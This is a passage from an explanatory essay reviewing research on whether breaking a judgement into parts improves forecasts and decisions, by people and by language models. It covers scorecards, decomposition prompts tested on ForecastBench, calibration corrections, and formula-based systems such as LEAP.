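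A null result can't rule out a modest benefit, but this one is consistent with the small test from 1975, in which students gained nothing by writing their own parts. People who write their own parts can choose ones that suit what they happen to know, but that freedom produced no measurable advantage in either experiment.

The shift from underestimates to overestimates may also reconcile the findings of Henrion and colleagues with those of MacGregor and Armstrong. MacGregor and Armstrong's figures show some signs of this shift, since at least three quarters of the decomposed estimates for wheat, athletic shoes and Argentine immigrants were too high. If people's direct guesses about huge numbers are often far too low, a method that raises estimates will help even when it overshoots. But if a direct guess is only slightly too low, the same increase produces an overestimate that may be just as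 bad.

Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) also asked for probability distributions over continuous quantities, and had more success. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition was more accurate than direct estimation for three quantities with true values of at least eight digits, including the 1986 sales of a chain of drug stores in Hawaii. That fits the pattern for very large numbers, but it does not show whether decomposition helps people estimate the chance of a single event, which is what the engineer needs.

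### Multiplying probabilities

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested forecasts of compound events, in which more than one thing has to happen, such as the engineer getting the permit and then finishing the contract. The 36 participants forecast the compound events directly and also judged the probability of each part, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities. The multiplied forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The researchers had expected compound events to be harder to forecast than simple ones, but found very little difference. That may be why decomposition didn't help, since people who can judge the whole about as well as the parts gain little from splitting it up.

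The form of the answer had a clearer effect. Of the 36 participants, 29 were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they stated odds. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people whose probabilities were logically consistent were not reliably better forecasters. Probabilities can obey the multiplication rule and still be wrong, so a model's consistent arithmetic is not evidence of calibration either.

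### One set of parts, four answers

A more recent experiment isolates the combination rule. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain to forecast three of other people's decisions within 30 days of April 2019: whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Participants earned more if their forecasts turned out well.

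Each participant first gave a direct probability. They then estimated two parts: the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, $b$, and the chance of success the person really had, $c$. Finally, they gave their direct forecast again. Someone might think, for example, that May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her real chance was 40%. The researchers combined such answers by four different rules:

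| Rule | Probability that the person acts | Result for $b=0.6$, $c=0.4$ | Brier score against direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 if $c>b$, 0 if $c<b$ | 0% | Worse |
| Ratio | $c/(c+b)$ | 40% | Better |
| Logit | $e^c/(e^c+e^b)$ | 45% | Better |
| Normal | $1-\Phi\big((b-c)/\sigma^2\big)$ | 42% if $\sigma^2=1$; 16% if $\sigma^2=0.2$ | Better |

In the last rule, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma^2$ represents the participant's uncertainty, which the researchers set higher for people who said they knew little about the topic. The parts are identical in all four rows. Whether decomposition beats direct judgement depends only on the formula, and changing the formula in this example moves the answer from 0% to 45%.

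Besides using the parts, the three successful rules all drew forecasts towards 50%, which protects people who would otherwise be confidently wrong. The effect is easiest to see in the logit rule. Both $b$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1, so the rule can only give probabilities between $1/(1+e)$, or 27%, and 73%. Its Brier score therefore ranges from 0.07 at best to 0.53 at worst, while a direct forecast can score anywhere from 0 to 1.

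This matches the participants' results. The weaker forecasters improved and the best ones got worse, and the logit rule had the strongest effect in both directions. Gomez and colleagues report that the normal rule likewise moved the forecasts of people with little knowledge towards 50%. Some of the gain therefore came from making forecasts less extreme, which could be done without decomposition by moving every direct forecast towards 50%. Testing whether the parts contributed anything more would require comparing direct and decomposed forecasts that are equally extreme.

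Even after recombination, about half of the forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The 288 direct forecasts also covered only three events, so a rule that did well on these questions might do badly on others.

About 30% of people's final direct forecasts differed from their first ones, and the average Brier score for those forecasts improved by 0.05. Thinking about the parts may have helped some people even before anyone applied a formula. But these people chose to revise, and the experiment had no group that spent the same time thinking about the question without decomposing it.

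### Why the results differ

The size of the original error explains much of the disagreement. People who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 30 can gain from answering smaller questions, even badly. Probability estimates usually leave less room for improvement, because they must fall between 0% and 100% and people can often make a reasonable guess about a familiar event. Very rare events may be an exception. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have the same trouble with tiny numbers as with huge ones, and gave the example of an American's yearly chance of dying of botulism, about one in 100 million.

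The rule for combining the parts clearly matters too. Multiplying estimates compounds errors in the same direction, which could explain some of the overestimates. The better rules in Gomez and colleagues' experiment limited how much a bad part could distort the final judgement.

The evidence on training is weaker. In their book on people with exceptional forecasting records, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner treat breaking questions into parts as a key to success. But these forecasters also practise, follow the news and revise their forecasts often, so we can't tell from their records how much decomposition contributes.

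In a 2006 review of 25 years of research on judgemental forecasting, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's direct ones. Most of the successes they cite involve series of figures such as monthly sales. In one study, people were more accurate when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another, they did better when they judged the effects of several special events one at a time instead of all at once. Neither task seems much like predicting whether someone will stay in a job.

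The review describes many other decomposition methods as resting on "an act of faith", or on the argument that a record of the steps makes a forecast easier to defend. This is useful to an official who must explain a decision, and the engineer might want to show a partner the scorecard, but a forecast that is easier to defend is not necessarily more accurate. The review also repeats a warning from the researchers Paul Goodwin and George Wright that decomposition can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people tire.

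### Rating the options can change the choice

In all the experiments so far, people estimated a number or a probability that could be checked. But the engineer wants help with a choice, and people who analyse their choices do not always choose better.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to judge brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is close to filling in a scorecard. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

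Wilson and Schooler explain the effect of each method differently. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. Rating many attributes can make judgements more moderate, so the options seem more alike. If the engineer filled in the scorecard by hand, this second effect might bring the scores for Toronto and Lisbon closer together and lower the engineer's confidence in either. This effect doesn't explain why a model's confidence would rise after scoring.

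Expert agreement is also an odd standard for jam, since someone who likes a sweet, runny jam isn't mistaken just because the tasters preferred another. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suspected that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, though they accept that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that new attitudes might even be better informed. In their experiment, people chose a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster than the others did, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

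This outcome is closer to what the engineer cares about, which is being glad of the choice afterwards. The researchers thought that people had relied on features that were easy to put into words, whether or not those features mattered to them. Salary is easier to put into words than how it feels to live a six-hour flight from one's parents, so a written list of criteria may give that feeling too little weight. But a poster is a small purchase, and people can make a mistake about a job offer by thinking too little as well as by thinking too much.

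### Letting arithmetic do the weighing

Scorecards do much better in studies of prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases in which people used several pieces of information about someone to predict an outcome that could be checked. A simple sum of the information was usually more accurate than the people, even when every item had the same weight. When judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.60 for an equally weighted sum of the same information.

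Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing relevant information and poor at combining it. Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which separate judgements combined by formula predicted the survival time of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than overall judgements did. These results support having a person choose the criteria and a formula combine the judgements.

They also depend on conditions that the engineer's scorecard may not meet. Each item needs a known direction, as when higher test scores generally go with better grades. Dawes's sums also used information about the students that existed before anyone made a prediction. When a model writes a 7 for "career prospects", that number is itself a judgement, and adding it up correctly doesn't remove any error in it. A higher correlation means the sum ranks people better, but turning the total into a probability still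 requires a record of outcomes.

If equal weights perform well, as Dawes found, whether career counts for 0.50 or 0.45 matters little for average accuracy over many cases. That difference can still decide a single close case, such as the choice between Toronto and Lisbon.

### Choosing the criteria first

People can also adjust their criteria to suit an option they already prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman, described as either streetwise or well educated, for a job such as police chief. Participants rated whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job, though they did not see him as having better qualities than an identically described woman. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

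Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, point out that the original samples were small and report a much larger replication that did not find the original pattern. Male evaluators favoured female candidates overall, especially when the researchers had made them feel objective. Female evaluators showed some discrimination against women, but that result depended on the method of analysis.

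In the replication, participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose hiring criteria that favoured women, the reverse of the earlier result. People may therefore still fit their criteria to the candidate they favour. Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose and wanted to avoid looking sexist. The replication was based on the first of the 2005 experiments, so it didn't test the effect of committing to criteria.

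Tierney and colleagues describe a separate study by Charles Ebersole that did test commitment, with parents and people who expected to become parents. Participants read about studies comparing home care with day care, which used different methods and reached different conclusions. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results. The others saw the results first, and tended to reject the method of any study that contradicted what they already believed about child care. This tendency disappeared among those who had committed themselves in advance.

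Ebersole's large study tested an effect of commitment that had been predicted in advance, which makes it better evidence than the hiring experiments. It suggests that people who name their standards early have less room to bend them later. But the participants were judging the quality of research rather than making a decision about their own children, and they chose between two methods that the researchers had provided. Committing to a standard stops people from changing it to suit the result, but does not ensure that the standard is good.

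The engineer could do the equivalent by writing down what matters before the offer from Toronto arrives, or by asking for criteria in a conversation that doesn't mention either city. A prompt that describes both options before asking for criteria doesn't offer this protection.

### Delaying the overall judgement

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony combined several of these ideas in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their "mediating assessments protocol" is for important decisions such as buying a company. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of things to assess. They then assess each one separately, based on the facts, and try not to let one assessment influence the next. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have completed all the assessments.

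In the protocol's last step, the decision-makers look at all the assessments and then use their judgement, whereas a scorecard would combine the scores with a formula. Kahneman traced the idea to the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers had been forming general impressions, which predicted later performance very poorly. He told them to score six traits one at a time, then close their eyes, imagine how the recruit would do as a soldier, and give an intuitive rating. By his account, the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the intuitive rating did about as well as the sum.

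That history gives some support to separate scoring and suggests that intuition can be useful if it comes last. It also partly conflicts with Dawes, since the formula had no clear advantage over the interviewer's final impression. But the interviewers gathered new information by asking factual questions about each recruit's past. When the engineer's model scores its own criteria, it has only the prompt and its training to draw on.

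The case for the protocol rests mainly on research into structured interviews like these, where organisations can track how many recruits perform. A company seldom buys enough companies to learn whether its 80% judgements are right 80% of the time, and the engineer will probably make only a few decisions as large as this one.

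## Do decomposition prompts improve language model forecasts?

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, whereas nobody can observe the life that the engineer in Lisbon doesn't choose. Researchers can ask a model how likely it is that a contract will run its full term, or that a central bank will raise interest rates by June, and score the answer once the date arrives. They can avoid the wait by asking about past events that took place after the model's training data ended.

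*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident. We therefore also need to know how far a prompt moves forecasts away from 50%, and whether the outcomes justify the move.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of 2024 or whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than on 8 December. The models' training data ended months earlier and they received only the question, so a longer prompt gave them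 more instructions but no new facts. The engineer's model also had no new facts when it wrote its scorecard.

The control prompt simply asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Most of the others added a single idea:

- Event decomposition asked for "key events or factors that contribute to the outcome", a probability for each, and a combined forecast.
- The Fermi prompt, named after a physicist known for rough estimates, told the model to "identify the main components influencing the outcome", estimate each one and combine them.
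- Bayesian reasoning began "Start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge". The model then had to update its forecast for each new piece of information.
- Propose-evaluate-select asked for five candidate answers, an evaluation of their strengths and weaknesses, and a choice of "the most promising answer".
- Chain of thought asked the model to work "step-by-step, explaining your reasoning at each stage", without saying what the steps should be.
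- Base rate first asked "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" before the model considered the details.

The table shows how extreme the forecasts were under these prompts and a few others. A positive change in Brier score means the forecasts were worse than the control's.

| Prompt | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.134 | – | – |
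| Bayesian reasoning | 0.199 | +0.030 | Yes |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 0.175 | +0.033 | Yes |
| Chain of thought | 0.172 | −0.011 | No |
| Fermi estimate | 0.172 | +0.008 | No |
| Event decomposition | 0.167 | +0.007 | No |
| Time decomposition | 0.162 | −0.008 | No |
| Base rate first | 0.159 | −0.011 | No |
| Pros and cons | 0.152 | −0.009 | No |
| Frequency out of 100 similar cases | 0.152 | −0.014 | No |

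Of the 37 alternatives to the control prompt, 34 made forecasts more extreme, moving them further from 50% on average. One of these told the model to take a deep breath. Another promised a tip that rose from nothing for a forecast of 50% to $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Event decomposition offered no such reward but produced slightly more extreme forecasts, with an average distance from 50% of 0.167, compared with 0.160 for the tip prompt. A warning to "be cautious of overconfidence" left the average distance at 0.137, about the same as without the warning.

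The prompts hardly changed forecast accuracy. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, only the Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select prompts differed significantly from the control, and both did worse. A simpler secondary analysis found small gains for two prompts that asked about base rates or similar cases and one that asked for a general principle to guide the reasoning. But this analysis treated four models' answers to the same question as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

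Event decomposition is unlikely to have a large benefit, at least for these models and questions. The result was null, and the uncertainty around the estimate ranges from an improvement of about 0.004 to a deterioration of about 0.018.

### Was the extra boldness justified?

The extremeness column doesn't show whether a prompt improved the forecasts. Chain of thought and the Fermi prompt produced equally extreme forecasts, but chain of thought scored slightly better than the control and the Fermi prompt scored slightly worse.

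Schoenegger and colleagues don't report calibration, but their published averages allow a rough check. Let $d$ be a forecast's distance from 50%. Let $s$ be the same distance, counted as positive when the forecast is on the right side of 50% and negative when it is on the wrong side. The Brier score is then

$$\text{BS} = 0.25 + \overline{d^2} - \overline{s}$$

where the bars denote averages. Boldness costs $\overline{d^2}$ and earns $\overline{s}$. A calibrated forecaster earns exactly twice the cost, and so scores $0.25 - \overline{d^2}$. A higher score than that means that the forecasts were, on balance, overconfident.

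The formula also allows a fairer test of decomposition. We can multiply every direct forecast's distance from 50% by the same factor, until the direct forecasts are as extreme as the decomposed ones. If decomposition does more than make forecasts extreme, the decomposed forecasts should beat these stretched ones.

| Prompt | Score if calibrated | Direct forecasts, stretched to match | Estimated actual score |
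|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.214 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.187 | 0.226 | 0.246 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.249 |
| Fermi estimate | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Event decomposition | 0.206 | 0.222 | 0.223 |
| Chain of thought | 0.197 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| Base rate first | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.205 |

The last column starts from the overall average Brier score of 0.216 and uses the raw differences between prompts from the secondary analysis. Its values are approximate, partly because the models refused some questions. With only 100 questions, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance.

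The direct forecasts were close to calibrated. With event decomposition, the models scored almost exactly what they would have scored if their direct forecasts had simply been moved further from 50%, so the more extreme forecasts seem to have added no information. The Fermi prompt did about the same. Bayesian reasoning did worse than moving the direct forecasts would have. Its forecasts were extreme enough that they would have scored 0.187 if calibrated, but they scored 0.246, barely better than forecasting 50% every time.

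Of the prompts that made forecasts more extreme, only chain of thought produced forecasts that the outcomes mostly supported. Its forecasts were as extreme as the Fermi prompt's. I would treat this result cautiously, because chain of thought's advantage over the control was not significant in the main analysis. Still, the result suggests that writing out reasons is less of a problem than turning them into separate probabilities and combining those.

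Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. Double counting could also explain the pattern, because the prompt told the models to update on every piece of information without checking whether the pieces were independent.

Propose-evaluate-select probably failed for another reason. The model chooses one of five candidate forecasts, so their errors can't cancel as they might in an average. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice on 498 ForecastBench questions. When a model read ten separate forecasts and picked the one it judged best, the Brier score was 0.1191. Averaging the ten gave a better score of 0.1140.

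### Scoring factors from 1 to 10

Real prompts usually combine several instructions, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. Some prompts combined the more promising ideas from the first study, while others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. They tested the same four models and added o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

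None of the prompts improved accuracy significantly. Asking for both a base rate and step-by-step reasoning changed the Brier score by 0.000 in the main analysis, although each had seemed mildly helpful alone. The researchers describe the results for the reasoning models as largely the same.

One of these prompts, which Anthropic's tool for improving prompts produced from the simple request, closely resembles the engineer's scorecard. The model had to list the relevant factors, present arguments for high and low probabilities, and rate each factor's impact from 1 to 10. It then had to combine the factors and their impacts into a probability, adjust for possible biases, and state a final forecast. The prompt's Brier score was 0.006 worse than the control's in the main analysis and 0.001 better in the simpler one, and neither difference was significant.

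This is perhaps the most direct evidence so far on criteria-then-decide prompting, because the model chose the factors, scored them and turned the scores into a probability that could be checked against the outcome. The procedure had no detectable effect on accuracy. The study doesn't report how extreme the forecasts were under each of the longer prompts, so we can't tell whether the scoring also made the models more confident. The factors were also chosen to predict whether an event would happen, and a model may be better or worse at choosing criteria like the engineer's, which concern what makes a job worth taking.

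In the main analysis, only one of the 18 prompts differed significantly from the control, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. Experienced human forecasters had written that prompt for ForecastBench. The model first gave odds for the event, then made up two or three related statements and gave new odds assuming each was true, and finally gave "all-things-considered" odds.

The procedure leaves out something that the model needs. Suppose the engineer has a 90% chance of completing the contract if the partner finds work in Toronto and a 50% chance if not. If the partner has a 30% chance of finding work, the overall chance is

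$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 62\%$$

The prompt requires the 90% but not the 50% or the 30%, so the model has to estimate how much the 90% should matter. If it generates mostly helpful developments, its forecast will tend to rise. The published averages fit that explanation. The mean forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

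### An earlier test, and how the mix of outcomes distorted it

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, had already found that breaking questions down worked poorly. They used PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The questions came from a prediction market where Google employees bet play money on future events. The main comparison covered 78 events open on 1 August 2022.

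In the breakdown method, the model wrote out sequences of events that could lead to the outcome, then sequences that could prevent it, and discussed them all before giving a probability. This method scored 0.1895, compared with 0.1221 for one basic prompt. On a second set of events, the scores were 0.1815 and 0.1062.

Part of this gap comes from the mix of outcomes. Only about a quarter of the 78 events happened, which favors any method that gives low probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing a Brier score with the score of a forecast that ignores what the questions say. Forecasting 25% for every event would have scored about 0.19, so the breakdown method did no better than that constant forecast. The basic prompt did better, but PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities whatever the question was. When the researchers reworded each event as its opposite, the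 average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 86%.

Pratt and colleagues therefore scored the events that happened and those that didn't separately, then averaged the two results.

| | Basic prompt | Forecaster prompt | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 0.3407 | 0.3334 | 0.2378 |
| Events that did not happen | 0.0503 | 0.0860 | 0.1728 |
| Equal weight to both | 0.1955 | 0.2097 | 0.2053 |

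With equal weights, the gap between the basic prompt and the breakdown nearly disappears. The breakdown did slightly better than the prompt in the middle column, which is arguably the fairer comparison because the breakdown's final stage also told the model to act as an expert forecaster.

This experiment is weak evidence that decomposition damages forecasts in general. It shows more clearly that decomposition can shift all the probabilities in one direction. PaLM 2 seems to have given an event a higher probability after writing out several routes to it, and asking for a rationale before the answer also raised its probabilities. Because the basic forecasts were mostly low, this shift often moved them towards 50%. Decomposition moved the later models' forecasts away from 50%, unlike PaLM 2's, so more steps need not mean more extreme forecasts.

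### Decomposition in newer forecasting systems

PaLM 2 is now very old, and the six models in the 2025 experiments date from 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 38-prompt comparison on models released in 2026. Newer models may handle probabilities better, or may already reason enough that an instruction to decompose adds little.

Researchers still write decomposition prompts. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells models to begin with a base rate, then work through "the few sub-questions that would most move your estimate", starting with the most decisive. This avoids long lists of weak factors. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) asks for independent factors that the starting probability doesn't already reflect, which guards against double counting, and then combines them by formula. These are sensible improvements on the 2025 prompts, but a model may not follow the instructions,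 and can call two factors independent when they aren't.

Testing the effect of sub-questions is harder when a model can search for news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) had a model write three to five informative sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions. The main questions were researched on 21 October 2025 and the sub-questions two days later, with a few further attempts on 27 October. Any advantage for the sub-questions could therefore come partly from fresher news. Even with identical dates, sub-questions lead a model to run more searches, so a fair test would give the direct forecast the same amount of research. The model in the engineer's chat looks nothing up, so decomposition has neither advantage there.

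### Do models hedge too much?

Alur and colleagues, at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, argue that language models make forecasts too close to 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% often gets 60%. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this. If models do this, a prompt that moves their forecasts further from 50% could improve their calibration.

Their examples are less convincing than their scores. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, and the index rose. But the model had estimated the historical frequency of such rises at about 61%, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

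The stronger evidence comes from a correction applied after the model has answered. The AIA Forecaster, the system that the Bridgewater team built, multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a fixed number, $\sqrt{3}$. In terms of probabilities,

$$p' = \frac{p^{\sqrt{3}}}{p^{\sqrt{3}} + (1-p)^{\sqrt{3}}}$$

A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81%, and 90% becomes 98%. Forecasts below 50% move down in the same way, and 50% doesn't change. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, this correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

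Whether the correction helps depends on how often the original forecasts come true. The correction raises a 70% forecast to 81%, which is closer to the truth only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two numbers. If they happen 70% of the time, the correction makes a calibrated forecast overconfident.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The same correction, with the same $\sqrt{3}$, worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

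The most likely explanation is that the two teams corrected different kinds of forecasts. The 2025 figures are for the average of ten o3 runs. The later paper's starting score of 0.1517 is for single runs, although the paper calls its starting forecasts ensemble means at one point.

An average of several runs can be too cautious even when no single run is, so the correction can improve the average while making single runs worse. Suppose the available evidence justifies 90%. Half the runs find a decisive news article and forecast 90%, while the other half miss it and forecast 50%. The average is 70%, which is too low, and the correction raises it to 81%. Applied to each run separately, the same correction leaves the 50% forecasts unchanged and raises the 90% forecasts to 98%, which is too high.

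When Alur and colleagues applied the correction to the median forecasts of people with exceptional forecasting records, a strength of 1.72 worked best, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$. Making the forecasts of skilled groups more extreme therefore also improves them, so the benefit in the 2025 test isn't good evidence that language models are especially underconfident.

Other differences between the two tests could also matter. They used different models and questions from different periods, and the single GPT-5.1 runs had a worse starting score. Pushing forecasts away from 50% does more harm when more of them are on the wrong side of it. The best strength for the correction already depended on the data in the 2025 test. Fitting it to another set of forecasting questions gave a score of 0.1104, a smaller improvement than the fixed $\sqrt{3}$ gave.

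The wording of the prompts is a less likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence. If that had made its forecasts more cautious, the correction should have helped more. The deterioration was also small, under 2%, and the paper doesn't report whether it was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that more extreme probabilities did not improve these single forecasts.

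The hedging argument therefore gives decomposition less support than it first seems to. If past outcomes show that a model's forecasts are too cautious, a fixed correction can move them further from 50% without changing their order, and researchers can check the size of that correction against the same outcomes. A decomposition prompt changes each forecast by an unknown amount and may put some on the wrong side of 50%. The engineer also asks only once, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs of the same forecasting prompt improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

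## Does it help to judge evidence separately and combine it by formula?

The engineer's model scored both cities and then chose 90% by judgement, without a rule linking that number to the scores. A system can instead use the model only for the separate judgements and compute the final answer with a fixed rule, much as Dawes's sums combined facts about students. Models prompted to reason like Bayesians still picked the final probability themselves.

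Some systems that compute the answer by formula are better calibrated than a model that decides freely. The gains are clearest when the pieces of evidence are documents found by a search. When the model writes the pieces itself, as in the engineer's case, researchers have mostly measured something other than the calibration of the final answer.

### From documents to a probability

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, start from the point where a search has already finished. An ordinary system would hand the model everything it found and ask for a forecast. LEAP works through four steps:

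1. It sets a prior, the probability of each answer before any document is considered. For a share price, it calculates the prior from recent prices. Otherwise the model supplies one from background knowledge, or every option starts equal.
2. It sends each document to the model in a separate request. The model sees the question and that document only, and reports how strongly the document supports or opposes each option. LEAP repeats the request ten times and weakens the judgement if the replies disagree.
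3. It groups documents that draw on the same source, which the model has to name, and keeps one from each group.
4. It combines the prior and the remaining judgements by Bayes' rule.

In its basic form, the last step is

$$P(\theta \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto P_0(\theta)\prod_{i} P_i(e_i \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the answer, $P_0$ is the prior and $P_i(e_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely document $i$ would be if $\theta$ were true. The model never sees the result and can't adjust it.

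Suppose a search about the engineer's contract finds a news report that the firm is expanding in Toronto, a blog post repeating that report, and a former employee's account of layoffs. The prior chance of completing the contract is 60%. In one of LEAP's conversion tables, strong support multiplies the odds by about 5.7 and strong opposition divides them by the same amount. If all three documents count as strong evidence, the estimate rises to 89%. If the blog post is excluded as a duplicate, the other two documents cancel out and the estimate returns to 60%.

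The 5.7 comes from the researchers' conversion tables, which they set before the final tests. Someone who types "judge each factor separately, then apply Bayes' rule" into a chat window provides no such table, so the model also has to make up the strengths.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a model that read the same documents all at once. They measured calibration on 60 tasks with one model, GPT-5.4-mini. LEAP's ECE was 0.088, against 0.184 for reading everything at once. Its overconfidence score was also lower, at 0.150 against 0.317. They describe this score as an average of the gaps where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over all answers, those gaps could not exceed the ECE, so the score must use a different scale and is useful mainly for comparing the two methods.

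Of the full benchmark's 347 tasks, 190 are research puzzles that already have an answer rather than forecasts. In one, the system had to identify a cathedral from clues about its age, grave slabs and position on a riverbank. The undivided method chose the wrong cathedral with 85% confidence, while LEAP chose the right one with 54%. LEAP's last step is arithmetic, so anyone can delete a document and recompute the answer. Deleting the page about grave slabs lowered the probability of the right cathedral by 25 percentage points.

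### The prior and the duplicates

The most informative results come from removing one part of LEAP at a time and from giving the undivided method some of LEAP's advantages. Each Brier score below is the squared error averaged over all the options in a question, so these scores aren't comparable with those reported elsewhere for yes-or-no forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All documents read at once | 0.269 | 0.184 |
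| Same, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Same, given the prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities instead of Bayes' rule | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated judgements | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Removing the prior hurt LEAP the most, leaving it worse calibrated than the undivided method, which read everything at once. Judgements about documents determine how far to move a probability, so the starting point matters a great deal when the documents are few or noisy. Adding the prior to the undivided method closed about a third of its ECE gap with LEAP.

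Without grouping, LEAP's ECE was 0.158, slightly worse than that of the undivided method with the same prior. Its Brier score was still better, so the separate judgements were useful, but the calibration advantage depended on catching duplicates, since one reason for moving to Toronto can otherwise be counted three times.

The size of the effect is surprising, because grouping only reduced the average number of documents per task from 5.1 to 4.4. Some of the effect could be due to chance, since sixty answers in ten bins average only six per bin, and the comparisons are reported without margins of error.

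A stricter version kept only one document per website, which left 3.7 documents per task. The ECE fell further, to 0.080, but the Brier score worsened from 0.206 to 0.214. Discarding evidence can improve calibration while making the forecasts less useful, probably because the system has less evidence for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Extra computation doesn't explain LEAP's advantage, because LEAP had a lower ECE than undivided answers that used about as much text. Full LEAP did better than the average of two undivided answers, and LEAP without repeated judgements did better than a single one.

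Averaging probabilities, which is simpler than applying Bayes' rule, achieved about three quarters of the improvement in ECE. This suggests that Bayes' rule itself may matter less than the rest of the procedure.

On the full benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested five models, and LEAP did not improve the Brier score for two of them.

| Model | All at once | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
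| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Chen and colleagues argue that LEAP improves calibration even where the Brier score stays flat. But their calibration figures come from GPT-5.4-mini, whose Brier score improved a lot, so these figures don't show how the other two models' confidence changed.

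In the table, the worse a model did when it read everything at once, the more it gained from LEAP. A model whose first score was bad by chance would tend to improve anyway, but the gains for the last two models are large. Gomez and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with human forecasters, where formulas helped the weak forecasters and hurt the best ones.

### Duplicate causes

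Two documents with different sources can still describe the same cause. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for duplicates among causes instead of documents. A model first extracts causal links from source texts, such as "a new client enables expansion", with a strength for each. CHAIN joins the links into chains that end at the event in question. It scores each chain by multiplying the strengths of its links, and discounts old evidence that is only distantly connected to the event.

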